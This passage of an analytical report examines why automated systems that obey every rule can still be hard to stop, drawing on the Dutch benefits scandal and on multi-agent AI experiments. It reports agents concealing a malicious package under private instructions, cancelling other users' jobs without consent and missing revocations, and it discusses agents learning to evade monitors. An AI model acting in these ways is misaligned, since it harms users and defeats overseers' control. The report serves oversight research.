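In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax administration, wrote that the administration had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. The National Ombudsman publicly recommended compensation that August. But the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, continued to accept the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and many parents waited years longer for compensation.

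Compliance caused more of the damage in the Netherlands than in Australia. Officials who reclaimed a whole year's benefit were applying the law as the highest administrative court, the Council of State, then interpreted it. Ministers could have proposed a milder law, parliament could have passed one, and the court could have changed its interpretation, as it eventually did. In 2021 the court acknowledged that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long.

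But officials broke rules in this case too. The tax administration kept relevant documents from parents and judges, and the Dutch data protection authority found the administration's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Neither scheme comes close to the future that Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which a state no longer needs its citizens. Courts, journalists and members of parliament eventually forced a correction, though far too late for many families.

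### The problem of many hands

The Dutch parliamentary committee that investigated the affair in 2020 spread the blame across the tax administration, ministers, parliament and the courts. So many people contribute to a government's decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980).

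Suppose a committee of five needs three votes to approve a harmful program, and all five vote for it. Each member can truthfully say the program would have passed without their vote. Knowledge can also be divided. One official knows the data are unreliable, another sees the letters that go out, and a third could halt the program but hears from neither.

Thompson preferred to judge each person by what they contributed, what they could have known and what they could have done about it. Blaming whoever is in charge is simpler, but that person may not have known, and blaming everyone treats the official who objected like the one who designed the program. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum added in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) that computers make blame harder to assign, because several organisations usually build a system together and people can blame the machine.

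A minister might be able to stop a program that nobody can fairly be blamed for, but blame affects whether people use the power they have. An official who halts benefits software by mistake will probably take the blame alone, while one who leaves faulty software running shares the blame with everyone else who did the same. Cautious officials therefore have a reason to do nothing, even when they have the authority to act.

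Robodebt suggests that investigators can sometimes work out who did what, even when many people were involved. The Royal Commission could compel witnesses and documents, and it established in detail who had received which advice. Automated systems that keep good logs might make that easier. But the commission reported more than three years after the income averaging had stopped, too late to help anyone stop it sooner.

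### A court order that lasts one night

In the following hypothetical case, every person and every AI complies, which makes it a candidate for the strict form. Three agencies handle benefits, and all three use AI agents. A welfare office decides who is eligible, a fraud unit looks for suspicious claims, and an appeals office reviews disputed decisions.

| Step | What happens | Observed before or assumed? |
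|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agencies automate their decisions and exchange records every night. | Governments have automated benefit checks and shared data. AI agents in all three roles are assumed. |
| 2 | An employer enters a yearly salary as a monthly one. The fraud unit flags the worker, and the welfare office stops the worker's benefit. | Misread income data produced false debts in Australia. The rest is assumed. |
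| 3 | The employer corrects the salary, but the flag remains. The fraud unit now cites the stopped benefit as evidence, and the welfare office cites the flag. The appeals office finds that the two records agree and rejects the appeal. | Assumed |
| 4 | Auditors check whether each agency followed its own rules. All three pass. | Simulated lenders passed their own checks while the market as a whole discriminated. The audits here are assumed. |
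| 5 | A court orders the welfare office to delete the flag and resume payment. It obeys the same day. | Courts and tribunals have cancelled automated debts. This order is assumed. |
| 6 | That night the welfare office receives the flag again from the other two agencies, and its agent stops the benefit, as its rules require. | Assumed |

The court's order fails because each agency copies any flag that a partner still holds. If only one or two of the three agencies delete the flag, the midnight exchange restores it. The flag disappears only if all three delete it between one exchange and the next. Nobody has defied the order, but its offset rate for this worker is 1.

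The court could solve this with a wider order telling all three agencies to delete the flag on the same day, so this is not yet resistance. It might not be able to do that if the fraud unit belonged to another country, or if the worker had sued only the welfare office. If thousands of workers were affected, the court might also have to repeat the order for each one, as the Australian tribunal did.

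Switching off all the agents would be far more disruptive. Suppose two million people receive benefits and the remaining caseworkers can make 50,000 decisions a week. They would need 40 weeks to review everyone, and many people could not wait that long for rent or food.

A cheaper remedy would be for the court to order the welfare office to keep paying anyone who is flagged until a caseworker has checked the evidence behind the flag. If 20,000 people were flagged and each received $400 a week, the office would pay out $8 million a week. If one in ten flagged claims were fraudulent, it would lose $800,000 of that. The caseworkers could check every flag within three days. The scenario becomes resistance only if this remedy also fails, perhaps because the caseworkers see only the same three records and confirm the error.

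A simpler design would prevent the loop. If one agency held the only copy of each flag and the others looked it up when needed, deleting it once would be enough. EU data protection law requires an organisation that corrects someone's data to tell everyone it has sent the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Even if the welfare office obeyed that rule, the message would help the worker only if the other two agencies acted on it before the next exchange.

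## What happens in experiments with groups of AI agents?

In the benefits scenario, a court order fails because each agency's AI accepts whatever the other two have on record. AI agents in experiments behave in much the same way. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations. Each agent had private files and could reach the others only by message. It found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents ran checks only when a task's rules required them.

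In one run, a security agent blocked a software release because it could not rule out that the release contained a malicious package. The release agent had private instructions to cover up the problem, and it obeyed them, withholding the evidence and approving the release. The security agent had no authority over the release agent. The run still scored 0.88 out of 1 for its outcome.

Software did much of the sorting of these runs, and Shekkizhar and colleagues say their results show which failures occur, not how often.

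### When permission is withdrawn

They describe 20 kinds of failure. The most relevant to a stop order is what they call temporal-validity failure, in which an agent loses track of when an approval, a revocation or a new rule takes effect. Suppose an agent reads at 9:58 that it may pay a supplier. Its owner withdraws permission at 10:00, and the agent pays at 10:01 without checking again. The agent has followed every instruction it had read, but it has made a payment its owner no longer allowed.

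Shekkizhar and colleagues give no rate or transcript for this failure. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured something close to it. In one of its tests, the personal assistants of 4, 8 or 16 people arranged a joint food order or booking, and one person made a special request, such as having only a side dish. An agent could complete the order before a message sent to it had appeared in the text it was working from. In at least 94% of completed orders, the request had gone to the agent that completed the order, but it had appeared in that agent's text in only 47–67% of cases, depending on the model. Groups honoured the request 56–68% of the time when it had appeared there and 19–36% when it hadn't.

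The researchers then reran the failed orders. With Claude Opus 5, 45.5% succeeded on a plain rerun, and 73.1% succeeded when software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Letting only one lead agent check out made almost no difference.

Agents could leave a stop order unread in the same way if it were sent as a message, so it would make sense to block irreversible actions until an agent has read any new orders. Heng's team of agents likewise kept to its command limit only when software enforced it. But we can't infer from these percentages how often agents would miss a stop order, because a request from someone else's assistant carries less weight than an order from an agent's own owner.

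### One agent for everyone, or one each?

*Worse Together* mainly compares one agent that serves every user with a team in which each user has a separate agent. The comparison covers 77 scenarios and five recent models, usually with 20 runs per scenario.

In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30% if they could message one another and 7% if they couldn't. Many agents never did anything. In teams of four Claude Sonnet 5 agents, 66% acted at some point, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did.

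Some agents also interfered with one another's work. Agents using GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher overall, so a measure of total output would have rewarded it.

In another set of scenarios, a clinic was fully booked, and an agent had to move someone's routine appointment to fit in an urgent patient. When facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams booked the urgent patient in time and rebooked the other one in 70% of cases, compared with 85% for a single agent. In 80% of the cases where an urgent patient missed the deadline, some agent had all the facts by the end, so missing information was usually not the reason. Clearer instructions, such as never to send an urgent patient elsewhere, raised the teams' success across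 all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% that a single agent had reached.

So these failures are often easy to fix if someone can give every agent the same instructions or change the software they share. Paliskara and colleagues point out that there may be nobody who can do this when agents interact without a common organiser. A single agent would also be easier to stop, because one order would be enough, but competing companies are unlikely to share an agent.

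### Nobody's job

Teams with one owner and one goal can fail too. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, running most setups about 30 times. All the agents used the same Claude model.

One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Doing both was impossible because 28 of the 100 patients in the final test had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% would cost $108,000, an average of $1,080 across all 100, before any spending on the other 73.

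With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, so it missed about 16 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A team's result on one task is therefore a poor predictor of its result on another.

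Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer wrote one part, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program. An agent on a team was also less likely to try to fix the program after seeing that it would miss patients. On average across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. The explanation worked less well for the news task, and it relies on another Claude model's reading of the transcripts.

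This is a small version of Thompson's problem of many hands, and the researchers tested remedies for it. Neither group chats nor having the agents review one another's work reliably helped, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and make one programmer responsible for the whole program's safety, with the power to change any file.

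All the models came from Anthropic. The gap partly reflects a different choice between two conflicting goals, because software that treats fewer patients also costs less. A safety lead would plausibly help a team carry out a stop order, since the lead can change parts that belong to other agents, but the study did not test this.

### Errors that agents share

*Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that two agents were wrong together about 3.5 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Neither agent was a language model. One was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and the other was a program that copies the answers to the most similar past cases.

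The two programs rated the severity of 82,332 records of network traffic, some of them from attacks. They were wrong 19.3% and 19.7% of the time. Both were wrong on 13.4% of the records, compared with the 3.8% (0.193 × 0.197) expected if their errors had been independent. This is a problem for any system that calls in a person only when its agents disagree, because 57% of the combined system's errors occurred when the two programs agreed. On hospital readmission data, the link between the two programs' errors was less than half as strong.

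*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) provides better evidence about language models. The experiments included 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents were copies of the same Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. The equivalent figure for the network programs is 52% (13.4/25.6). The comparison is rough because, as Bhardwaj and colleagues warn, such percentages can mislead when agents fail at different rates.

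Giving one agent a different model weakened the link. Once the models differed, choosing one from a different company did not weaken it significantly further. A regulator replacing a faulty AI should therefore check which model the replacement runs on, not just who sells it.

### Overturning a group's habits

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) came closer to intervening in a running group. It used groups of 24 to 48 agents, with every agent in a group running on the same language model. The agents met in random pairs, and each chose a name from a list, usually of single letters. Both gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last few meetings, and nobody told them they belonged to a group. The groups still settled on one name, within about 15 rounds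 for three of the four models.

Groups of agents could develop a preference that their members did not start with. When one model's agents chose between the letters Q and M, they picked M 51% of the time at their first meeting and 56% at their third, because they reacted differently to the same history depending on which letter had succeeded. Testing a new agent on its own would not have revealed this.

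Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers introduced agents that always used the other one. These agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group to overturn the convention, depending on the model and the name. Groups using Llama 3.1 abandoned their weaker convention without any of these agents.

A low threshold could help an overseer. If an order to one agent in 48 led all 48 to change, the offset rate would be −47, because the other 47 would add to the order's effect instead of undoing it. But an easy change can be hard to reverse. In *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), a committed 3% of a large group using a DeepSeek model could move the group from one convention to another, but moving it back took more than 63%. Some conventions could not be restored directly by a committed group of any size, though going through a third convention occasionally worked.

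Which agents receive the order also matters. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of 10,000 agents in which a few had far more connections than the rest. The median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% when they had the most connections, 16% when the researchers placed them at random, and 35% when they had the fewest.

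Barrie and Törnberg object that language models may recognise this kind of game from their training data and reproduce the known result. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models they asked described a game against one partner, not a population. They add that a memorised script would not explain why a minority can overturn a settled convention. This is a good defence of the tipping result, but the agents had nothing at stake in choosing one letter over another. A convention that made money for their owners might be much harder to overturn.

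### Has anyone stopped a running group?

Only the convention experiments intervened after a group had settled. The committed agents then stayed in the group, so the experiments did not test whether the old convention would return if those agents left. Srinivasan and colleagues set each team's structure before it started work. Paliskara and colleagues tried some of their remedies by rerunning failed tasks rather than by correcting a group partway through. Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded failures without trying to reverse them, and the two studies of shared errors measured how often agents failed together.

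Calvano and colleagues measured recovery after forced price cuts, but their pricing programs received no order that they could obey or disobey. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes a test that sends an order to halt to a single agent. The order arrives after the agent's first or second command, either as a message or inside that command's output. The test counts any further commands and includes runs without the order for comparison. Because the test involves only one agent, no other agent can take over the work.

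None of these studies sent a stop order to a running group of agents with different owners and then measured how much of the activity resumed. Someone may have done this elsewhere, but the experiment would be worth running even so.

### The missing experiment

Suppose ten agents sell the same product to simulated customers. Each has its own owner, private instructions and account. In each run, once sales are steady, the researchers order none, three or all ten of the agents to stop selling by a set deadline. For each agent, they log when the order arrived, when the agent read it, and everything the agent sold afterwards. The runs with no order provide a baseline for comparison.

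The separate logs are needed because the same total can have opposite causes. Suppose ten agents normally sell 10 units a day each, for a total of 100, and the total falls to 91 after three of them are ordered to stop. If those three stopped completely and the other seven sold 21 more units, every agent complied and the offset rate is 21/30, or 0.7. If the three cut their sales by a total of only 9 units and the others changed nothing, the offset rate is 0 and the problem is disobedience.

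The order to all ten matters most because it is the widest available. Under that order, sales would stop unless something else adjusted, so the experiment should let new sellers enter and customers stockpile before the deadline. It should also put a price on customers going without the product, or it would miss their dependence on it.

The researchers would have to decide exactly what the order stops. *The Law of Stop* (2026) lists at least six places where someone could halt an agent, from the model to the power supply. Stopping the model may not cancel instructions it has already issued, and an agent that loses one tool may switch to another. To test compliance, the researchers would have to give the order in words, because cutting off a tool would test the technical controls instead.

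Agents with spare capacity and instructions to maximise profit will almost certainly replace the missing sales, so the result would mostly reflect the setup. Varying what the other seven agents know would be more informative. In half the runs, they could learn that the regulator had stopped their rivals because the product was hurting people. If they then warned their owners or held back, and the offset rate fell sharply, this would support Christiano's view that well-aligned AIs would help avert such failures. If they reported the harm and their owners told them to carry on, the result would look more like Critch's story.

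The amount of computation required may be one reason such experiments are rare. Running 74 scenarios from *Worse Together* once each with Opus 5 teams takes about 3.4 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), or 46 million per scenario. At that rate, an experiment with three versions of the order, two levels of knowledge and 30 runs of each combination would need 180 runs and about 8 billion tokens. Results from far fewer runs would be hard to interpret because runs with the same setup can end very differently, as they did in Amar's supply chain games.

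### From ten agents to an economy

Many social simulations use language models as stand-ins for people, but it is hard to show that the models behave like people. A critical review makes this point in its title, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls the method "emerging but still unreliable". The objection is weaker when a study is about the AI agents themselves, as Flint Ashery and colleagues say theirs is. But the customers, owners and regulators in the proposed experiment would still be stand-ins for people, and the offset rate would depend on how quickly customers switched sellers and how much it cost to open a new business.

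Results from small groups also don't scale up in a simple way. In *Worse Together*, larger teams had a smaller share of active agents. Flint and colleagues found that the size of the minority needed to overturn a convention could rise or fall as a group grew, before levelling off. For most of the models Passaro and colleagues tested, conventions were easier to overturn in a network than in a group where every agent could meet every other. An experiment with a small, fully mixed group can therefore overstate how robust a convention would be in a real market, where most firms deal with only a few others.

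Some mechanisms are much easier to study this way than others. A run lasting a few hours can show agents missing an order or replacing a rival's sales, but not a hospital losing its experienced buyers over five years, so researchers would have to build dependence into the simulation as an assumption. Models also change quickly, and the sepsis gap ranged from about 1 point to 59 among five models from the same company.

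Experiments like these are more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting the offset rate in a real economy. Researchers could make such a prediction credible by simulating a real market where a regulator has already ordered some sellers to stop, and checking whether the simulated offset rate matches the real one.

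## Which early signs would reveal the problem?

A regulator wants to know early, before anyone needs to stop a market, whether it is becoming hard to stop. Researchers can run a simulated market thirty times with an order to stop and thirty times without one, but the regulator has only one market. The seven measurements below could help, and each would track at least one of the six mechanisms that make obedient systems hard to stop.

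| What to measure | Who holds the data | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset rate after a small intervention | A regulator that can see every seller's output | Replacement | Rivals may have room to replace one seller but not five |
| Time from an order to the actual stop | Firms that run the agents | Speed, divided authority | The lead agent may stop while agents it started keep running |
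| Losses per hour of stoppage | Firms, their customers and insurers | Dependence | Stocks hide the cost of the first hours |
| Time to replace a supplier or model | Firms and their suppliers | Dependence, correlated failure | Every firm may be counting on the same substitute |
| Share of functions people can still perform by hand | Employers | Dependence | Staff may manage ten cases in a test but not ten thousand |
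| Similarity of decisions across firms | Exchanges, marketplaces and model suppliers | Correlated failure | Firms may act alike because they face the same costs |
| Share of work that AI leads without human steering | Developers and employers | Selection, dependence | Firms define "lead" differently |

The first row needs particular care because a small test can exaggerate resistance. Suppose ten firms each make 10 units and could make 2 more. If one firm stops, the other nine could add 18 units, more than enough to replace the missing 10, so the offset rate could reach 1. If five firms stop, the other five can add only 10 of the missing 50, so the rate is at most 0.2. A small test can also understate resistance, because losing five sellers might attract new firms that losing one would not.

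Losses per hour depend just as much on how long the stop lasts. A wholesaler with ten days of stock can stop ordering for 240 hours before its customers notice.

The time it takes to stop agents depends on whether it is measured from the first warning or from the order to stop. According to the August 2026 study by Reid and colleagues for the Australian government, the agents that searched for a nonexistent contact list each spent more than eight hours on it before a person stepped in to end the search. People had already corrected the agents repeatedly without ending the search, so it would make sense to record the time from first warning to order separately from the time from order to stop. The measurement also has to continue until the last agent has stopped. Reid and colleagues warn that agents started by another agent can keep working unseen after it shuts down, unless the shutdown signal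 is passed down to them or they have a time limit.

### Who collects these figures now?

No regulator appears to publish an offset rate for AI, but economists estimate something very similar for climate policy. They call it leakage, the share of a cut in emissions that reappears in countries without the policy. Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford (2012), in *The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy*, compared twelve economic models and found leakage of 5% to 19%, with an average of 12%, which corresponds to an offset rate of about 0.12. These figures come from models because nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the policy, and an offset rate for AI would have the same weakness.

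Finance has the best data on suppliers and stoppages. The European Central Bank asks large banks how hard their outsourced functions would be to move, and EU rules require financial firms to report what serious technology incidents cost them. Data elsewhere is scattered. The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude, which is one of the few public figures on how long replacing a model takes. Germany's competition authority receives petrol stations' price changes, so it could measure how similarly the stations set prices.

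Few employers publish what their staff can still do by hand, but aviation researchers have tested this in pilots. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports on 16 airline pilots who flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their control of the aircraft held up fairly well. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are usually automated, such as tracking their position without a map display. An employer that tested only whether staff could operate the manual system might therefore overestimate how well they would do the whole job without automation.

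Even complete records from every firm might not show what the firms are doing together. Each firm can see its own agents but not the pattern they form with other firms' agents, a problem Reid and colleagues call the population-scale monitoring gap. Counting agents can also be misleading. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 90 each. If a thousand agents make the same decision, they could belong to a thousand firms with a shared fault or to just a dozen people.

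Public accident records don't fill the gap. Reid and colleagues point out that incident databases mostly hold failures that are already public, while companies rarely report the subtler ones they catch themselves. A rise in recorded incidents could therefore mean that agents are failing more often or that companies are reporting failures more openly.

### How much of the work does AI lead?

Developers publish more about this indicator than about most of the others, but their figures measure different things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's share of the company's code was more than 80% in May 2026. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI generates 75% of new code at Google, up from 25% in October 2024, and people then review it. These shares don't measure who decides what code to write. Anthropic's *Agentic coding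 and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

Two later figures come closer to measuring whether people or AI lead the work. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

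Anthropic's and Google's figures measure different things, so we can't conclude from them that Anthropic has handed over twice as much work to AI. Anthropic's estimate covers research as well as code, relies on ratings by its own models, and counts supervised work as led by AI. Google's figure is a share of code changes, which vary widely in size. If AI makes 12 of a team's 100 changes on its own, but those 12 account for only 2% of the team's effort, AI's share is 12% measured by changes and 2% measured by effort.

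A trend within one company is more informative, provided the company doesn't change its definition. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. As AI gets better at these choices, a laboratory that insists on having people make them gives up more, and that loss drives selection.

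Even an accurate figure for the share of work that AI leads would not show whether people could take that work back. If Anthropic's researchers could resume everything Claude leads tomorrow, stopping Claude would slow the company down but not weaken its control. It is also unclear how much the company would slow down. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but did not yet believe it was twice as fast. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October. Yet The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. A laboratory would learn more about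 its dependence by pausing all AI-led work for a week than from any of these statements.

### Prices that barely move

Competition authorities have long looked for hidden coordination in public data. One screen looks for unusually stable prices, because cartel members have to agree on every change and may prefer to leave prices alone. Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues (2006), in *A Variance Screen for Collusion*, studied companies that had rigged their bids to sell frozen perch to the US military. When the conspiracy collapsed, the average price fell by 16%, and the standard deviation, which measures how much prices vary, more than tripled. The economists then looked for clusters of petrol stations with similarly steady prices in Louisville, Kentucky, and found none, which could mean that there was no collusion or that the screen missed it.

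Other screens have led to real cases. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie and Schultz (1994) looked at 100 heavily traded shares priced in eighths of a dollar. For 70 of them, dealers almost never quoted an odd eighth, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. After newspapers reported the finding, dealers in some of the largest shares began using odd eighths almost at once, and the gap narrowed. Official investigations followed, and dealers paid about $1 billion to settle a lawsuit.

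Huber and Imhof (2019), in *Machine Learning with Screens for Detecting Bid-Rigging Cartels*, combined several screens to classify Swiss construction tenders as rigged or competitive, and classified more than 80% correctly. They could check their results because investigators had already established which tenders were rigged. Nobody has a comparable record of which AI-run markets resisted an order.

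These screens also assume that colluding sellers behave like human cartels. Software doesn't need a meeting to change a price, so two programs could adjust prices to their costs every hour and still keep a high margin. A search for stable prices would miss them. Reid and colleagues suggest watching for synchronised price moves and for sellers that respond alike to changes in demand. But if the wholesale price of petrol rises by 5 cents, every station may add 5 cents on the same day without any collusion. The regulator needs cost data to distinguish collusion from a shared rise in costs.

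Sellers may also learn to avoid a screen. If they know it flags prices that stay still for a month, they can have their software move prices a little each week. Agents could learn to do this without being told to if their training rewarded them for avoiding alarms, so Reid and colleagues advise developers to keep monitors' scores out of that training. They also want the levels that trigger automatic limits on shared resources to stay secret. Firms can evade a limit more easily if they can see exactly where it is. Keeping these levels secret is compatible with the proposal by Danielsson and Uthemann that central banks should announce in advance when emergency lending will start, because a promise to lend calms banks only if they know about it.

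### Did a measure warn of the 2010 crash?

*Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High-Frequency World* (Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, 2012) argues that a measure called VPIN, the volume-synchronised probability of informed trading, gave more than two hours' warning of the 2010 flash crash. VPIN rises when trading is heavily one-sided. The firms that normally take the other side may then be losing money to people who know more than they do, and may withdraw.

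To calculate VPIN, an analyst divides trading into buckets of equal volume, estimates how much of each bucket was buying and how much was selling, and divides the average difference by the bucket size. Suppose five buckets hold 1,000 contracts each, and buyers initiated the trades for 500, 550, 600, 700 and 800 of those contracts. The differences between buying and selling are 0, 100, 200, 400 and 600. Their average is 260, and dividing by 1,000 gives a VPIN of 0.26.

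According to Easley and colleagues, VPIN was in the top 10% of its historical range by 11:55 a.m. on 6 May 2010 and in the top 5% by 1:08 p.m. It reached its highest level on record at 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the crash began.

Andersen and Bondarenko (2014), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recalculated the measure and found that it peaked after the crash and predicted short-run volatility poorly. Its apparent success came mainly from a mechanical link with how heavily people were trading. Part of the problem is that the method infers the split between buying and selling from price changes, so a sharp fall in price automatically counts as heavy selling. Easley and colleagues replied that the critics had not applied their measure as defined. In a 2015 follow-up, Andersen and Bondarenko reported that VPIN added nothing to predictions of volatility once they accounted for trading volume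 and recent volatility.

Andersen and Bondarenko's argument is stronger, because a warning system should outperform the simpler data it is built from. Even on the more favourable account, an exchange would have struggled to use the warning. If it had paused trading whenever a reading fell in the top tenth, it would have paused at one reading in ten, far more often than crashes like that of 2010 occur.

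### When recovery slows down

Ecologists and climate scientists use a more general warning sign called critical slowing down. Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, beyond which they shift abruptly to a different state (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009, *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions*).

Suppose a shock pushes a fish population 10 tonnes below its normal level. If half of the remaining shortfall disappears each month, 0.6 tonnes are left after four months. If a tenth disappears each month, 6.6 tonnes are left, so new shocks arrive before the population has recovered from earlier ones. Shocks of the same size would produce about four times as much variance in the slow population as in the fast one. Scientists can therefore watch for slowing recovery without disturbing the population themselves, by checking whether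 variance is rising or whether each month increasingly resembles the one before.

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment on a whole lake in which the method worked. The researchers gradually added largemouth bass to a lake full of smaller fish and compared it with an undisturbed lake nearby. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing.

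In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) found rising variability before major American stock market crashes, but no consistent slowing of recovery. Variability can also rise just because the shocks get bigger, which would be a false alarm for this kind of tipping point. If a sudden outside shock tipped a stable system, there would be no slowing to detect.

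Studying past disasters makes early warning signs look more reliable than they are. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated populations that were not approaching a tipping point and picked out those that had collapsed by chance. The selected populations showed the supposed warning signs unusually often, because a population drifting towards collapse by chance looks much like one losing its stability. The same objection applies to judging VPIN by its readings on the day of a famous crash.

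For resistance to oversight, slow recovery from a disturbance might be good news. The pricing programs studied by Calvano and colleagues returned to their high prices within about seven periods of a forced cut. If they had taken seventy, customers would have had low prices for longer and a regulator would have had more time to act. Ecologists treat slow recovery as a warning because they fear that a lake will lose its good state. A regulator fears that a bad state will return, so it has more reason to worry about markets where high prices return quickly.

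### Why most alarms would be false

Even a fairly accurate sign gives mostly false alarms when the problem is rare. Suppose 1% of automated systems are resistant, and a sign catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the rest. Among 10,000 systems, it would flag 90 of the 100 resistant ones and 495 of the other 9,900, so only about 15% of its 585 alarms would be correct.

A second sign would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first sign's. If it were equally accurate, it would flag 81 of the 90 resistant systems that the first sign flagged and about 25 of the 495 others, so about 77% of the systems flagged by both would be resistant. But two signs that use the same data often make the same mistakes. If the second sign repeated half of the first sign's false alarms, only about 25% of the systems flagged by both would be resistant.

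Regulators can also look where the problem is more likely. If they checked only systems that hospitals couldn't easily do without, and 20% of those were resistant, the original sign would be right 82% of the time.

An alarm that is right 15% of the time may still be useful if the response is cheap. If a short test costs $50,000 and finding a resistant system early saves $2 million, testing all 585 flagged systems would cost about $29 million and save up to $180 million. Shutting down all 585 would needlessly disrupt the 495 that aren't resistant.

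All these rates are invented. To estimate real ones, researchers would need one set of systems known to be resistant and another known not to be. No such sets exist for the strict form, in which people and firms comply too, so nobody knows how accurate any of the seven indicators would be.

### Working backwards from a failed order

Engineers who build aircraft and chemical plants also have to look for failures that have never happened. One of their methods, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats an accident as a failure of control rather than a chain of component failures, so it can find dangers even when every component works as intended. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to systems that contain AI.

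The method has four steps. In the earlier example of the medicine wholesalers, the analyst first lists the losses to prevent, which are harm to patients from unsafe batches and from going without medicine. Second, the analyst maps who controls what and what information comes back. The regulator gives orders to the wholesalers, the wholesalers run the ordering model, and reports of bad batches and low stocks return to the regulator.

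In the third step, the analyst asks how each order could be unsafe. The regulator might fail to order a stop that is needed, order one that does more harm than good, order it at the wrong time, or keep it in force for too long or not long enough. In the scenario, the order was right but too short, because the regulator lifted it before the wholesalers could manage without the model. In the fourth step, the analyst traces why this happened. Perhaps the regulator didn't know that stocks would run out before new buyers were trained. If so, two figures are worth collecting in advance: how long stocks last at a reduced rate of ordering and how long training takes.

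Some of the causes that Barrett and colleagues list would never show up in a test of the AI. People in charge may see that they should take a system offline but be unwilling to, because their organisation relies on it or powerful interests want it kept running. Governments may relax a safety rule because nothing has gone wrong, even if that was luck. Because controls tend to weaken in this way, Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and checks on every significant change, and a missed audit is a weak warning sign.

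The method lists ways a system could fail, but it doesn't estimate how likely each one is and can't guarantee that the list is complete. Barrett and colleagues also studied only the simplest arrangement, in which people control one process that includes AI. They left to future work systems with several AI agents and systems with no single controller, where divided authority and replacement matter most.

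### Stop drills

A stop drill gives a regulator data that would otherwise come only from an emergency. Netflix has long used a program called Chaos Monkey, which switches off some of its servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. Reid and colleagues recommend a similar test for groups of AI agents, in which testers make one agent unavailable, delay its answers or corrupt its output, then see whether the others contain the fault or spread it.

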